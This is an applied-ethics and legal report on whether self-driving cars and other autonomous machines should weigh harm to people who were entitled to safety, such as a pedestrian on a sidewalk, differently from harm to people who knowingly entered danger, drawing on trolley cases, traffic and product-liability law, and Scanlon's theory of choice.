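# Reasonable expectation of safety and the moral weighing of harms by autonomous machines

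## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

A person has a reasonable expectation of safety when she can justifiably rely on a certain place or activity not to expose her to a certain danger. Someone walking along a sidewalk has this expectation about cars, while someone who enters a motor race knows that she may crash. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about whether an autonomous car, drone or rocket that cannot avoid putting somebody at risk should treat harm to a person who was entitled to safety as worse than the same harm to a person who had knowingly gone into danger. Most writing on the question concerns self-driving cars, which already move among pedestrians on ordinary streets.

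This report uses one example throughout. A self-driving car's brakes fail as it approaches a crossing where two people have stepped into the road against a red signal. The car can stay in its lane and hit them, or steer onto the sidewalk and hit one person walking there. These are its only options, and anyone it hits will die.

Judged by expected deaths alone, the car should steer onto the sidewalk, since that means one death instead of two. Many people hesitate to accept this. The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin raised nearly the same case, with two people walking carelessly in the road. Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018) comment in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* that it seems unfair for the pedestrian on the sidewalk to suffer for the others' inattention.

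Despite this hesitation, most people still accept endangering someone on the sidewalk to spare more people in the road. Bergmann and colleagues put 189 people in a virtual-reality car heading for a group of adults, where the only alternative was to hit one person on the sidewalk. When the group had two people, 85 percent swerved onto the sidewalk. In a later experiment at the same university, reported in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019) showed people both outcomes and asked which was more acceptable. Using a statistical model, they estimated a 0.84 probability of choosing to endanger the smaller group, which was on the sidewalk, but mean confidence in the choice was only about 62 out of 100. In neither scenario were the people in the road ignoring a red signal, so these figures come from a milder case than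 the one above.

### The trolley case

The sidewalk case derives from a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot published in 1967. The driver of a runaway trolley can stay on the track and kill five workmen, or steer onto another track and kill one. Most people think the driver may steer toward the one, but that a surgeon may not kill one patient and use the organs to save five others, even though one person would die instead of five in both cases. Foot's explanation was that the driver chooses between killing one and killing five, whereas the surgeon chooses between killing one and letting five die. In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) uses the two cases to argue against the view that harm is all that matters in a crash.

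The men on Foot's tracks are all there because they are at work. (Judith Jarvis Thomson later changed this by putting invited picnickers on the side track.) Frances Kamm and Antti Kauppinen have both objected that road traffic is different, because some of the people at risk in a real crash may have caused the danger and others may have taken every precaution (reported in Nyholm 2023, *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*).

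### Expected harm, claims and rights

Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. A reactor with a 0.01 percent chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people has an expected harm of one death. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) gives this example and also works through a Google patent in which a self-driving car sits behind a truck that hides the traffic light. Moving into the left lane would give the car a better view, at some small risk. The patent scores hitting a pedestrian at 100,000 points and puts the probability at 0.001 percent, which makes a penalty of 1 point. Losing the view from a camera's present position scores 10 points with a probability of 10 percent, which also makes a penalty of 1. The scores are only illustrations, but they show that a designer who uses this method may have to give a remote chance of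 hitting a pedestrian the same weight as a much larger chance of a slightly worse view.

A designer who considers only how to minimise expected harm will get some odd results. Goodall imagines a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. The car would always hit the rider with the helmet, because that rider is more likely to survive, and many people would find this unfair.

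Discussing unfairness requires another notion, that of a claim. A claim is something a person can demand of others, here that they not harm her or expose her to risk. Claims differ in strength. A pedestrian has a claim that a passing driver not break her leg, and a much weaker one that he not soak her with puddle water. A right, here, is a claim strong enough to hold even when overriding it would do more good in total. The patient in the surgeon's case has such a right if most people judge that case correctly.

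Designers who want a machine to respect claims can assign a weight to a person's expected harm. The machine multiplies the expected harm by this number before adding it to everyone else's. A weight below 1 is a discount. If a test drone's software gives the pilot a weight of 0.5, a 2 percent chance of killing the pilot counts as 1 percent.

A risk limit is the most risk that the machine may impose on a person or group. For example, a limit might let a car overtake a cyclist only if the chance of contact stays below, say, one in a million, no matter how much waiting would delay its passengers.

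A prohibition rules out an option regardless of how much total harm each option would cause. An example is "Never steer onto an occupied sidewalk." The German government's ethics commission on automated driving adopted a broader prohibition, which Kallioinen and colleagues quote: those involved in creating the risks of mobility "must not sacrifice non-involved parties".

These devices lead to different results as the number of people in the road grows. However much weight the designers give the person on the sidewalk, some number of people in the road will outweigh it. Under the prohibition, no number is enough. A risk limit is equally insensitive to numbers, but it allows small risks, which people seem to want. Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, describe a car with five passengers that can escape an oncoming truck only by swerving toward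 an elderly pedestrian. They suggest that many people may reject the swerve if it is certain to kill him but think it right if the chance of killing him is 1 percent. A risk limit can express both judgements, whereas a flat ban on swerving toward pedestrians forbids the swerve even at 1 percent.

### Why a machine's choice differs from a driver's reflex

*A Deeper Look at Autonomous Vehicle Ethics* describes how a human driver in an emergency reacts by reflex and instinct within about two seconds. Other people tend to excuse a bad swerve for that reason, but the same excuse doesn't apply to software. According to Nyholm and Smids, people make the morally important decision at the planning stage, when they decide how the car will respond to an accident. On the road, the car only carries out that decision, which Goodall adds was sometimes made years earlier.

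The planners Nyholm and Smids have in mind are ordinary citizens, lawyers, ethicists, engineers, risk experts and manufacturers. They are not in the car, and they would have to negotiate a rule that all of them can accept. That rule will then govern a great many journeys. According to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly wants 20,000. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* notes that Waymo's vehicles have driven more than 200 million miles autonomously. While a driver who swerves decides one crash, a manufacturer that writes a rule for swerving decides every crash that fits the rule, for people it will never meet.

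The planners and the car also have to choose under uncertainty. Goodall gives the example of a vehicle that must decide whether to change lanes. It is 90 percent confident that there is a pedestrian on the sidewalk ahead, puts the chance that she will run into the road at 70 percent, and is 98 percent certain that its blind spot is clear. In the case of the truck and the elderly pedestrian, Nyholm and Smids list what the car could only estimate: how heavy the truck's load is, how slippery the road is, whether the passengers are wearing seat belts, whether the truck driver will brake at the last moment, and whether the pedestrian will jump clear.

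Nyholm and Smids mention, crediting a reviewer, that minimising the expected number of deaths seems more fitting as an aim for people who plan in advance than as a standard for judging what a driver did in a sudden emergency. That aim would favour steering onto the sidewalk. But planners also have time to consider facts about the people at risk that no driver could take in, and Nyholm and Smids think planners should consider everything morally relevant. So planning in advance does not by itself settle that the number of deaths should decide the matter, and planners can't cite lack of time, as a driver could, for ignoring other considerations.

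### Small risks and forced choices

A self-driving car mostly distributes small risks, and very little of what it does resembles the sidewalk case. Goodall's examples are the car's position in its lane, the room it leaves a pedestrian, and its following distance. Speed also affects risk, since a car approaching a crossing must slow by some amount in case somebody steps out. So does the choice of route, since the operator of a delivery drone can send it over a river or over a playground.

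Each such choice moves a little risk from some people to others. Goodall discusses a second patent, for a car in the middle lane of a freeway with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. The car edges away from the truck and toward the small car to keep the total danger down. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would then have slightly fewer crashes than the drivers of small cars, without either group having been asked. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) collected about 40 million answers to crash dilemmas in an online survey. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, they also observe that cars will have to divide up risk among road users even where harm is merely possible. Azim Shariff, a member of that team, calls this the "statistical trolley problem" in Inside Science. A car's exact position on the road looks harmless nearly every time, but over millions or billions of repetitions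 it determines whether more cyclists or more passengers die.

A forced choice is the limiting case, in which the probabilities are close to 1 and only two options remain. In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, Davnall (2019) argues that even then the choice will not be difficult, because braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, given what a car can know and how its tyres grip. This argument does not apply to the sidewalk case, but only because the car's brakes have failed, which also makes the case rarer.

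Keeling replies to such doubts that a case can be useful even if it never happens. No real gas is an ideal gas, yet the ideal gas law describes quite well how changes in pressure, volume and temperature are related in real gases. A simplified crash can similarly show which features of an action matter morally. Keeling makes the point precise with the standard model of choice under risk, in which the decision-maker assigns a probability to each possible state of the world and a value to each action's outcome in each state, then picks the action with the highest probability-weighted sum of values. Trolley cases inform the values, which better probabilities cannot supply.

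This seems right as far as it goes, but it is less helpful for risk limits. When every risk is either 0 or 1, a limit and a prohibition lead to the same verdict on the sidewalk case, so we have to look at small risks to find out which one a person believes in.

### Five facts about an exposed person

Someone who feels that the pedestrian on the sidewalk has the stronger claim may be responding to any of several facts about the people in the case. Phrases like "innocent bystander" do not distinguish between these facts.

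A predictive expectation is a belief about what will happen, and it can be mistaken. For example, a visitor from a country where traffic keeps to the other side may look the wrong way and step into the road expecting no car. A normative expectation is what a person is entitled to expect, and it can hold even where harm is likely. A woman who lives beside a bend where cars keep leaving the road may predict that one will eventually end up on her sidewalk, but she is still entitled to walk there in safety. Bergmann and colleagues mean entitlement when they write that people on a sidewalk have "a reasonable expectation of safety", since they connect it with traffic law and a right to additional protection.

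Accepting a risk is different from knowing about it. A stunt driver who has studied the plan for a crash and freely agreed to perform it has accepted the risk. A farm worker who walks home along an unlit road because there is no other route knows the danger just as well, but has hardly accepted it.

In the sidewalk case, it is less clear than it looks what the people at risk caused. The two pedestrians did not cause the brakes to fail, but if they had waited for the signal, the car would have had an empty lane ahead of it.

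They certainly broke a rule, but breaking a rule is different from endangering someone. A person can cross a deserted street against the signal and endanger no one, and a driver who faints without warning can cause a pile-up without breaking any rule. Breaking a rule also doesn't automatically cancel what others owe the person who broke it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), a mathematical safety model, allows a car with a green light to assume that a pedestrian waiting at the crossing will stay on the sidewalk. But it also requires cars to brake for pedestrians who have entered the road at a safe distance, even if those pedestrians didn't have priority.

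Two related cases separate some of these facts. Edmond Awad, a co-creator of the Moral Machine, described one to a seminar of science journalists at MIT (KSJ, 2018). A car with failed brakes must hit either one person who is crossing legally or two jaywalkers. Everyone is in the roadway, and the two sides differ only in number and in whether they are breaking the rules. In the virtual street that Kallioinen and colleagues built, the people are in different places, but nobody ignores a signal. In the sidewalk case, the two people differ from the one in both place and rule-breaking, so someone can be quite sure of a verdict without knowing which of the facts led to it.

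## When an expectation of safety is reasonable

A pedestrian on a quiet sidewalk normally has both a predictive and a normative expectation of safety. She believes that no car will hit her, and she is entitled to have drivers stay off the sidewalk. The distinction matters when someone has only one of these expectations.

The woman who lives beside the bend is entitled to safety from passing cars, although she doesn't predict it. If her entitlement depended on her prediction, each car that left the road would weaken it, and drivers would owe her less the worse they drove. That can't be right, so her entitlement must have another basis.

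A jammed crossing signal can lead a pedestrian to expect safety he isn't entitled to. Suppose the signal shows a green walking figure all morning while the cars also have a green light. The city has taped an out-of-order notice to the pole, but a man looking at his phone doesn't read it and steps out, confident that the signal is holding the traffic back. Because of the notice, he is no longer entitled to have the traffic held for him, although he can still demand that a driver who sees him brake. The case is harder without the notice. He would then be entitled to rely on the signal, but his claim would be mainly against the city, which maintains it, because the approaching driver also has a green light and has promised him nothing.

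An entitlement to safety is therefore a claim against particular people about a particular danger. It is usually a claim that they take care, since a pedestrian can demand that drivers stay off the sidewalk but can hardly demand that no driver ever have a stroke.

Hübner and White (2018) use both senses in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* when they argue for special protection for people on sidewalks and in roadside cafés. They first write that such people "may reasonably expect to be safe where they are", and later that an uninvolved person may "legitimately" assume she is safe. The second wording suits their purpose better because they want to show that these people have stronger claims, and a well-founded forecast doesn't give anyone a claim.

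### What can ground the entitlement

The most obvious ground for expecting safety is a legal rule. Germany's traffic regulations, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung* (2013), require vehicles to use the carriageway, so a pedestrian on the sidewalk can demand that cars keep off it. But she has to share it with cyclists under eight, who generally must ride there and must not endanger anyone walking.

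A small child is a hard case for this ground. A four-year-old who chases a ball into the road has broken the same rule as an adult who steps out in front of traffic. If people earned their protection by keeping the rule, the child would have lost it. The German regulations still require drivers to slow down and be ready to brake so that they exclude any danger to children. A child that young, like a baby in a pram, also relies on nothing, because he doesn't know there is anything to rely on. The definition of a reasonable expectation as justified reliance therefore has to be extended to include what a competent person in their place, or a parent, would be justified in relying on.

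An explicit assurance can also entitle someone to expect safety. Hübner and White take their example from Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1976 variation on the trolley case. Five railway workmen on the main track know that it is dangerous and receive higher wages for the risk. The mayor has invited a picnicker to lunch on the side track and guaranteed that no trolley will come. The mayor must decide which track a runaway trolley takes. Thomson thinks that the picnicker has a stronger claim against the mayor than the workmen do, and that he should let the five die.

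The example combines a promise to one side with a warning and extra pay to the other, so it can't show how much the promise matters on its own. The mayor who made the promise also controls the switch. If a stranger controlled it instead, it would be much less clear that the mayor's guarantee bound her.

The same problem arises when a closed road reopens without notice. Suppose a city closes a street to vehicles and puts up a sign with a promise to keep it closed until the end of August. Families get used to walking down the middle. On the 20th a contractor removes the barriers overnight, and in the morning a self-driving car arrives with an updated map that correctly shows the street as open. The legal rule that protected the walkers has lapsed, but it seems wrong to say that their entitlement vanished before any of them could have found out. They plainly have a complaint against the city.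 A complaint against the car's operator would require arguing that a company using public streets is also bound by the city's promise. That is plausible if the operator works under a city permit, and less so if it only drives where anyone may drive.

Custom is a weaker basis for expecting safety. In some towns, drivers stop for anyone standing at the kerb, even where no law requires it, and local people step out almost without looking. Under German traffic regulations, however, a road user may rely on another person giving up priority only after the two have come to an understanding.

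Suppose a tourist from one of these courteous towns steps out in a city where drivers don't stop. Her belief that they will stop is natural, given her experience, but it rests on a practice from somewhere else, so she isn't entitled to rely on it here. A tourist from a city where motorcycles routinely use the sidewalk walks nervously, close to the wall, but he is just as entitled to expect safety here as the locals who stroll down the middle. The case of the woman beside the bend shows that bad practice can't take an entitlement away either. Practice seems to count only when the people who follow it have invited others to rely on it.

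A pedestrian can reasonably expect safety even where nothing physically separates her from traffic. A kerb or a row of bollards makes harm less likely and shows everybody where cars belong, but someone walking along the edge of a country road with no sidewalk has neither. If separation were necessary, she would have no entitlement to safety, and people would lose protection because their council never built them a sidewalk. German law protects her by requiring drivers to go slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see. Motor vehicles overtaking a pedestrian must also leave at least 1.5 metres in towns and 2 metres outside them. She is entitled to expect drivers to follow these rules, but not to expect a road without cars.

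Separation isn't enough to make an expectation of safety reasonable either. A trespasser who climbs into a test track and sits behind a wall of tyres may be well shielded, but nobody has committed to keeping him safe there.

On a city sidewalk, the law, the kerb and long practice all support a pedestrian's expectation of safety, which helps to explain why people find the case so clear. A machine that counted only sidewalks as safe places would misjudge a country road without one, where a pedestrian's expectation of safety may still be reasonable.

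### The European product liability standard

European law has described product safety in terms of entitlement for decades. Under Article 7 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Article 4 defines "product" to include software, so the program that steers a car is a product, just as its brakes are. The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring their own laws into line. Products marketed earlier stay under the directive of 1985.

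According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs in the text from the Council of the European Union, courts should judge safety objectively, by what the public at large is entitled to expect rather than by what the injured person believed. The recitals also mention a legitimate expectation that designers build software to prevent hazardous behaviour. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm the behaviour causes. Courts have to take foreseeable carelessness into account, including the way children behave.

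In the sidewalk case, the failed brakes would probably be enough to make the car defective, regardless of how it steered. Anyone injured by a defective product can claim compensation, whether they bought it, rode in it or were walking past. If the car hit the two people who crossed against the red signal, a court could reduce their compensation for their own fault under Article 13, but as a separate step after finding the car defective. If the car hit the pedestrian on the sidewalk, the manufacturer could not reduce her compensation by blaming the two people in the road, because other people's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce what it owes her.

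The directive therefore separates how safe a product must be from what an injured person did wrong, two questions that people easily confuse when they discuss crashes. It doesn't settle which way the car should have steered. The wording of Article 7 would let a lawyer argue either that the public is entitled to expect a car never to aim at an occupied sidewalk or that it is entitled to expect the fewest deaths.

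### The principle of trust in traffic law

German and Austrian traffic law comes closer to the choice a driver faces. Under the principle of trust (*Vertrauensgrundsatz*), a road user who follows the rules may assume that others will too. Austria wrote the principle into section 3 of its road traffic act, which JUSLINE's *§ 3 StVO 1960* reproduces. Germany's top civil court applies it as case law.

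The principle limits how much care people must take. Without it, a driver with a green light would have to crawl past every pedestrian at the kerb in case one jumped out. The Austrian Supreme Court (OGH, 1994) therefore described section 3 as a statutory form of "permitted risk". The same idea underlies the mathematical safety model that lets a car with a green light assume a waiting pedestrian will stay put.

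Austrian law excludes four groups from this trust: children, people with impaired sight who carry a white cane or wear a yellow armband, people with an obvious physical impairment, and people whose conduct shows that they can't grasp the dangers of traffic or act accordingly. Drivers must slow down and be ready to brake so that they put none of these people in danger. The German regulations impose the same duty towards children, people who need help and older people. They name older people as such, while Austrian drivers have to respond to visible frailty.

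Under these exceptions, protection does not depend on reliability: a driver owes a child more care than an adult because the child's behaviour is harder to predict. The OGH (1970) ruled that no road user may trust even schoolchildren to follow the rules, that drivers must slow almost to walking pace when children are walking along the edge of the road, and that 40 km/h is too fast. In another line of decisions, the OGH (1974) limited the exception to places where drivers must expect children on the roadway, so they need not drive that slowly everywhere.

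Drivers' trust in adults also has limits. One night in June 2014, a man ran across the road on a two-lane bridge, and a car hit him in the far lane. The appeal court in Berlin rejected his claim for half his losses. It held that the driver didn't need to react until the man crossed the centre line, because until then the driver could trust him to stop there. Germany's federal court, the Bundesgerichtshof, overturned this decision in *Schadensersatz nach unfallbedingter Kollision eines Fahrzeugs mit Fußgänger* (2023) and sent the case back. It accepted that a driver needn't expect an adult to step out right in front of the car. But it held that this driver could not assume the man would stop, because he was already running across the road, at 12 to 18 km/h by an expert's estimate, and had given no sign of having seen the car.

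An even older Austrian ruling (OGH, 1961) holds that anyone who fails to take proper care cannot rely on the principle, and that drivers cannot apply it to road users they never noticed. A company whose car failed to detect a pedestrian could therefore hardly rely on it.

People can be entitled to safety and still have a duty to look out for themselves. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's public accident insurers, summarises a case in which the federal court held that pedestrians on a protected crossing may not trust drivers blindly. They must at least glance to each side, and wait if a car is dangerously close. The court found that the pedestrian in this case was not at fault.

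The principle of trust gives little support to giving less weight to the lives of people who break the rules. It helps determine whether a driver should have slowed down earlier. Once the two people in the sidewalk case are visibly in the road, it is no longer reasonable to assume that they will wait, and the car must respond to where they are. The Bundesgerichtshof confirmed that a pedestrian's gross violation of the traffic rules may eliminate a compensation claim based only on the ordinary danger of running a car. But losing compensation is very different from having one's life count for less when the car responds to a danger.

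### The circularity objection

Suppose manufacturers program their cars to give less weight to people in the road, on the grounds that those people have no reasonable expectation of safety. Once the public learns of this, anyone who steps into the road knows that the cars will give her less protection, so she can't reasonably expect to be safe. The manufacturers' justification is then true only because they acted on it.

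The same reasoning would also justify the opposite rule. If manufacturers announced that their cars would steer onto sidewalks whenever this saved lives, pedestrians would soon stop predicting that they would be safe there. Because the reasoning supports any rule once it is in force, it gives no grounds for choosing one rule over another.

The same problem arises in American privacy law. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and since *Katz v. United States* (1967) courts have asked whether a person actually expected privacy and whether society recognises that expectation as reasonable. In the standard example of the problem, from *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the government announces on national television that it will start entering homes without warrants, and people might then stop expecting privacy at home. The US Supreme Court said that "a normative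 inquiry would be proper" in such a case. It also described a refugee from a totalitarian country who wrongly assumes that the police are listening to his calls. Like the nervous tourist on the sidewalk, he expects too little, but his low expectation doesn't reduce what he is entitled to.

The court made little use of this reasoning in *Smith* itself. The police had asked a telephone company to record the numbers a robbery suspect dialled. The court held that he had no legitimate expectation of privacy in those numbers, partly because telephone users know the company can record them, and said he had "assumed the risk" of disclosure. It thus came close to treating knowledge of a practice as acceptance of it, although the alternative was to do without a telephone.

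In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that police investigating a robbery had conducted a search when they obtained location data on phones within 150 metres of a credit union. A Google service had recorded each user's position about every two minutes. A lower court had reasoned that the suspect exposed the data voluntarily, but Justice Elena Kagan wrote that users don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that the suspect had no reasonable expectation of privacy. Crossing a street is at least as ordinary as carrying a phone, so by Kagan's reasoning people shouldn't lose protection merely because they know what the machines around them do.

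How strongly expectations follow rules is partly an empirical question. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court unanimously gave the contents of mobile phones more protection. Survey respondents then expected slightly more privacy in their phones, but only if they had heard of the ruling, and the effect was gone a year later. A published rule for crashes might change pedestrians' beliefs just as little, though people who encounter the cars every day could learn faster than people who read about a court case.

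Even if people's expectations hardly change, the objection still applies in a broader form. Donelson (2021), in *The Real Problem with Katz Circularity*, argues that the real worry is courts using improperly reduced expectations, whatever reduced them, as a reason to withhold protection. He proposes that courts stop asking what the person actually expected. The equivalent rule for a car would ignore what pedestrians actually expect. But calling a reduction improper requires an independent account of what people are entitled to expect, and ignoring their actual expectations doesn't provide one.

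The usual reply to the objection is that an entitlement depends on what people are owed, not on what they predict. This reply succeeds against manufacturers, because they can't reduce anyone's entitlement by announcing that they will disregard it. Similarly, under the recitals to the European directive, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

It works less well against lawmakers, because a legal rule is itself part of what entitles people to expect safety. If a parliament required cars to give people in the road less weight, the requirement would change what the law says those people are owed, which a company can't do by itself. The European directive allows for this. Courts assessing a defect must consider the relevant safety requirements, and a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the defect resulted from complying with the law.

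Some circular justifications of this kind are harmless. Drivers in Germany are entitled to expect oncoming traffic on their left only because the rule there is to drive on the right. If the rule were to drive on the left, they would be entitled to expect it on their right. The circularity is harmless here because drivers need some rule and either one treats them alike. But a rule about whom a car should endanger puts some people at risk for the benefit of others, so its defenders have to show that it would be fair to the people put at risk before they had adjusted to it.

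For the two people at the red signal, that argument could begin with the fact that they could have crossed safely by waiting, as everyone is required to do. This reason doesn't depend on how manufacturers program their cars. The argument can't begin with the claim that the road is dangerous, because the car is part of the danger. The option of waiting safely doesn't cover the child chasing his ball or the woman on the country road, who had nowhere else to walk.

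## What changes when someone knowingly enters danger

The two people at the red signal could have waited on the sidewalk, and they surely knew that cars use the road. But like the farm worker on the unlit road, they may have known of the risk of being hit without accepting it. Even accepting that risk would be different from consenting to harm.

A boxer consents to harm, because he agrees to let his opponent punch him. A bungee jumper accepts the risk that the cord might fail, but she hasn't agreed to any injury, and she would have every reason to object if someone cut the cord.

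English lawyers distinguish a person who knows of a danger (*sciens*) from one who willingly accepts it (*volens*). Under the maxim *volenti non fit injuria* (a willing person suffers no wrong), a defendant owes no compensation to an injured person who willingly accepted the risk. The defendant must show more than that the injured person knew of it.

### What courts require

The worker in *Smith v Baker & Sons* (1891) was holding a drill in place while a steam crane swung stones over his head. He had complained that this was dangerous but kept working, and a stone fell and struck him. The Court of Appeal ruled that he had voluntarily assumed the risk. According to Legal Helpdesk Lawyers' *Smith v Charles Baker & Sons*, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed this decision. It held that a worker doesn't lose his claim merely by staying in a job he knows to be dangerous.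 Whether he agreed to the risk is a question of fact, and there was no evidence that this man had. According to a legal textbook quoted by the research firm Alexi, knowledge of a risk may be evidence of an agreement to run it, "but it is nothing more".

In *Imperial Chemical Industries Ltd v Shatwell* (1964), the House of Lords found that two brothers who fired explosive charges in a quarry had accepted the risk of injury. They were supposed to test the wiring from inside a shelter, but their wire was too short. Instead of waiting for another worker to fetch more, they tested it in the open, which both the company and a statutory regulation had forbidden. A charge exploded and injured them, and each sued the company for the other's negligence. Lord Reid held that a man who chose not to believe the warnings couldn't claim afterwards that he hadn't appreciated the risk.

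The drill holder could avoid the stones only by giving up his work, whereas the brothers in *Shatwell* could have avoided the danger by waiting for the wire. Their company was also not itself at fault. Lord Reid added that an employer who persistently broke a safety rule couldn't use a worker's agreement to escape liability.

Spectators accept some risks by attending an event. In *Wooldridge v Sumner* (1962), a photographer at a London horse show took fright as a galloping horse approached, tried to pull a woman off a bench, and stepped or fell into the horse's path. The Court of Appeal held that the rider had not been negligent, reasoning that people who watch a fast competition expect competitors to concentrate on winning and to make some mistakes in split-second decisions. Spectators accept errors of judgement and lapses of skill, but not reckless disregard for their safety.

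"Acceptance" can mean consenting to a risk of injury or consenting to a lack of care, and Lord Justice Diplock distinguished the two in *Wooldridge*. The volenti defence becomes relevant only once a defendant has done something wrong, and it then requires the injured person to have consented to the lack of care. The photographer had not consented to any lack of care, but he lost because a rider in a competition owes spectators less care than a rider in the street owes passers-by.

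*Titchener v British Railways Board* (1983) concerned a fifteen-year-old girl and her boyfriend who took a short cut across a railway line through a gap in the fence. A train killed him and seriously injured her. The railway knew about the path leading to the gap, or would have found it on a reasonable inspection. The girl admitted that she knew the danger, had crossed before and normally looked out for trains. "It was just a chance I took", she said. The House of Lords held that the railway had no duty to her to provide a better fence and that she had in any case accepted the risk. Nobody had suggested that the driver did anything wrong. Lord Fraser observed that the girl had accepted only the danger from trains running in the ordinary way, so her acceptance would not have covered a negligently driven train.

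These cases suggest four conditions for accepting a risk. The person must know of the particular danger that harms her, not just that the place is dangerous. She must have a reasonable alternative. Her choice must be voluntary, which threats, immaturity or severe drunkenness can prevent even if she has an alternative. The risk must also be inherent in the activity. Courts are quite reluctant to find that an adult's choice was involuntary. In *Morris v Murray*, a drunk man went flying with a drunk pilot, who crashed. The Court of Appeal found that the passenger had understood the risk well enough to accept it, since he had driven the pilot to the airfield and helped him start the engine.

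Accepting a risk is different from being careless. A bungee jumper who checks every buckle accepts a risk but takes care. Someone can also be careless without accepting a risk, like a man who walks into the road looking at his phone. English courts can reduce a careless person's compensation instead of refusing it. Lord Pearce noted in *Shatwell* that courts had become more reluctant to apply the all-or-nothing volenti defence since gaining this power.

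Even someone who meets all four conditions has accepted only a chance of harm. A racing driver who accepts that a rival may misjudge a corner and hit him hasn't agreed that a marshal may steer a runaway truck at him to spare two mechanics. Germany's constitutional court likewise refused in 2006 to infer that people who board a plane would agree to the air force shooting it down. So if accepting a risk should affect whom a machine endangers, it would have to be because the person who accepted it has a weaker complaint about the harm than someone who accepted no risk, not because she agreed to the machine's choice.

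### Scanlon's two explanations

In *The Significance of Choice*, Scanlon (1986) asked why a warning should weaken a person's complaint. As a contractualist, he judges an act by whether it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject. In his example, town officials must move hazardous waste before it seeps into the water supply. They fence off the sites, wet the waste down, cover the trucks and warn people to stay indoors. Some chemicals will still escape, and they can damage the lungs of unusually sensitive people.

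In Scanlon's example, two people are harmed. One never heard about the danger and went for his usual walk. The other heard the warnings but didn't take them seriously, and she sneaked past the guards and climbed the fence to see how the work was going. Scanlon stipulates that the officials did all that anyone could reasonably expect, so neither person can complain, but the reasons seem to differ. The officials could have reached the first person only at excessive cost, whereas the second seems to have given up her complaint by climbing the fence.

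Under what Scanlon calls the Forfeiture View, a person who knowingly passes up a chance to avoid harm can't complain of the harm afterwards, even if her choice wasn't foolish. Scanlon imagines a third person who learns of the danger on a perfect day for an outdoor project. She considers her age and health and decides that the project is worth the risk to her. Her decision isn't a mistake, but she is just as responsible for what happens to her as the woman on the fence.

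Scanlon rejects the Forfeiture View and defends what he calls the Value of Choice theory. People often have good reason to want outcomes to depend on their choices. Diners order their own food because they usually know what they will like, and a husband may want to pick an anniversary present himself so that it expresses his feelings. Nobody wants the opportunity to inhale toxic dust, so in the waste case a choice is valuable only as protection. The woman who climbed the fence had this protection, but the walker did not. On this theory, her complaint is weaker because the officials gave her the opportunity to avoid the dust. Her decision to climb the fence shows that she had this opportunity, but does not weaken her complaint any further.

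One of Scanlon's arguments concerns a man who hears the warning, forgets it, and is exercising in his yard when the trucks go by. He never decided to take a risk, but Scanlon thinks he has no more of a complaint than the woman. *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (Scanlon, 2013) gives a similar example of a gym that is closing and tells its members to empty their lockers by 1 April. If a member means to collect his shoes but forgets, the owners may still dispose of them because he had the choice to collect them, even though he never decided to give them away.

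Scanlon argues that a contractualist can reject the Forfeiture View because people can reasonably want some protection against their own mistakes. Principles apply over many occasions, and people know that they sometimes choose badly even when they know better. Someone can therefore reasonably object to a principle that leaves her to avoid a harm, even if she could avoid it with little sacrifice.

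The Forfeiture View requires designers to consider what a pedestrian was thinking when she stepped off the kerb, while the Value of Choice theory requires them to consider whether she had a working signal, a clear view and a tolerable wait. A city can check the signal, view and wait at each crossing in advance, but a car's cameras can hardly show whether a pedestrian consciously took a chance.

### Curious and Walker

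In *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility*, Voorhoeve adapts Scanlon's example into a choice between two information campaigns, only one of which officials can afford. Inform Everyone sends every resident a standard warning about a hazardous site. The warning will make one person, Curious, want to visit the site, where she will develop incurable emphysema. Vivid Warning uses images so striking that even Curious will stay at home, but it costs more per leaflet and will miss one resident, Walker, who will take his daily stroll and suffer equally severe harm. The officials can predict that each policy will have one victim, but not who it will be.

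Voorhoeve expects most people to prioritize protecting Walker, because only Curious could avoid the harm by choosing well. He argues that the Value of Choice theory can't justify this priority. If a warning is valuable because it makes harm less likely, the standard warning was worth nothing to Curious, since it led her to go to the site. Scanlon answers that officials may rely on what people in general have reason to want, partly because finding out about each individual would be too burdensome. Voorhoeve replies that these officials already have the information they need, because they know how a population responds to different warnings, just as governments know that pictures on cigarette packets work better than text.

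The Forfeiture View does support protecting Walker, since Curious gave up her complaint and he did not. To show what is wrong with the view, Voorhoeve replaces Vivid Warning with a third policy, Low Emissions. Under this policy, the officials cover the excavation, so Curious has nothing to see and exposure causes only a week's cough. The cover is so expensive that the warnings will again fail to reach Walker.

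| Policy | What happens to Walker | What happens to Curious |
|---|---|---|
| Inform Everyone | Gets the warning and stays healthy | Gets the warning, visits the site and develops emphysema |
| Vivid Warning | Misses the warning and suffers severe, permanent damage to his health | Gets the warning and stays healthy |
| Low Emissions | Misses the warning and coughs for a week | Gets the warning and stays healthy |

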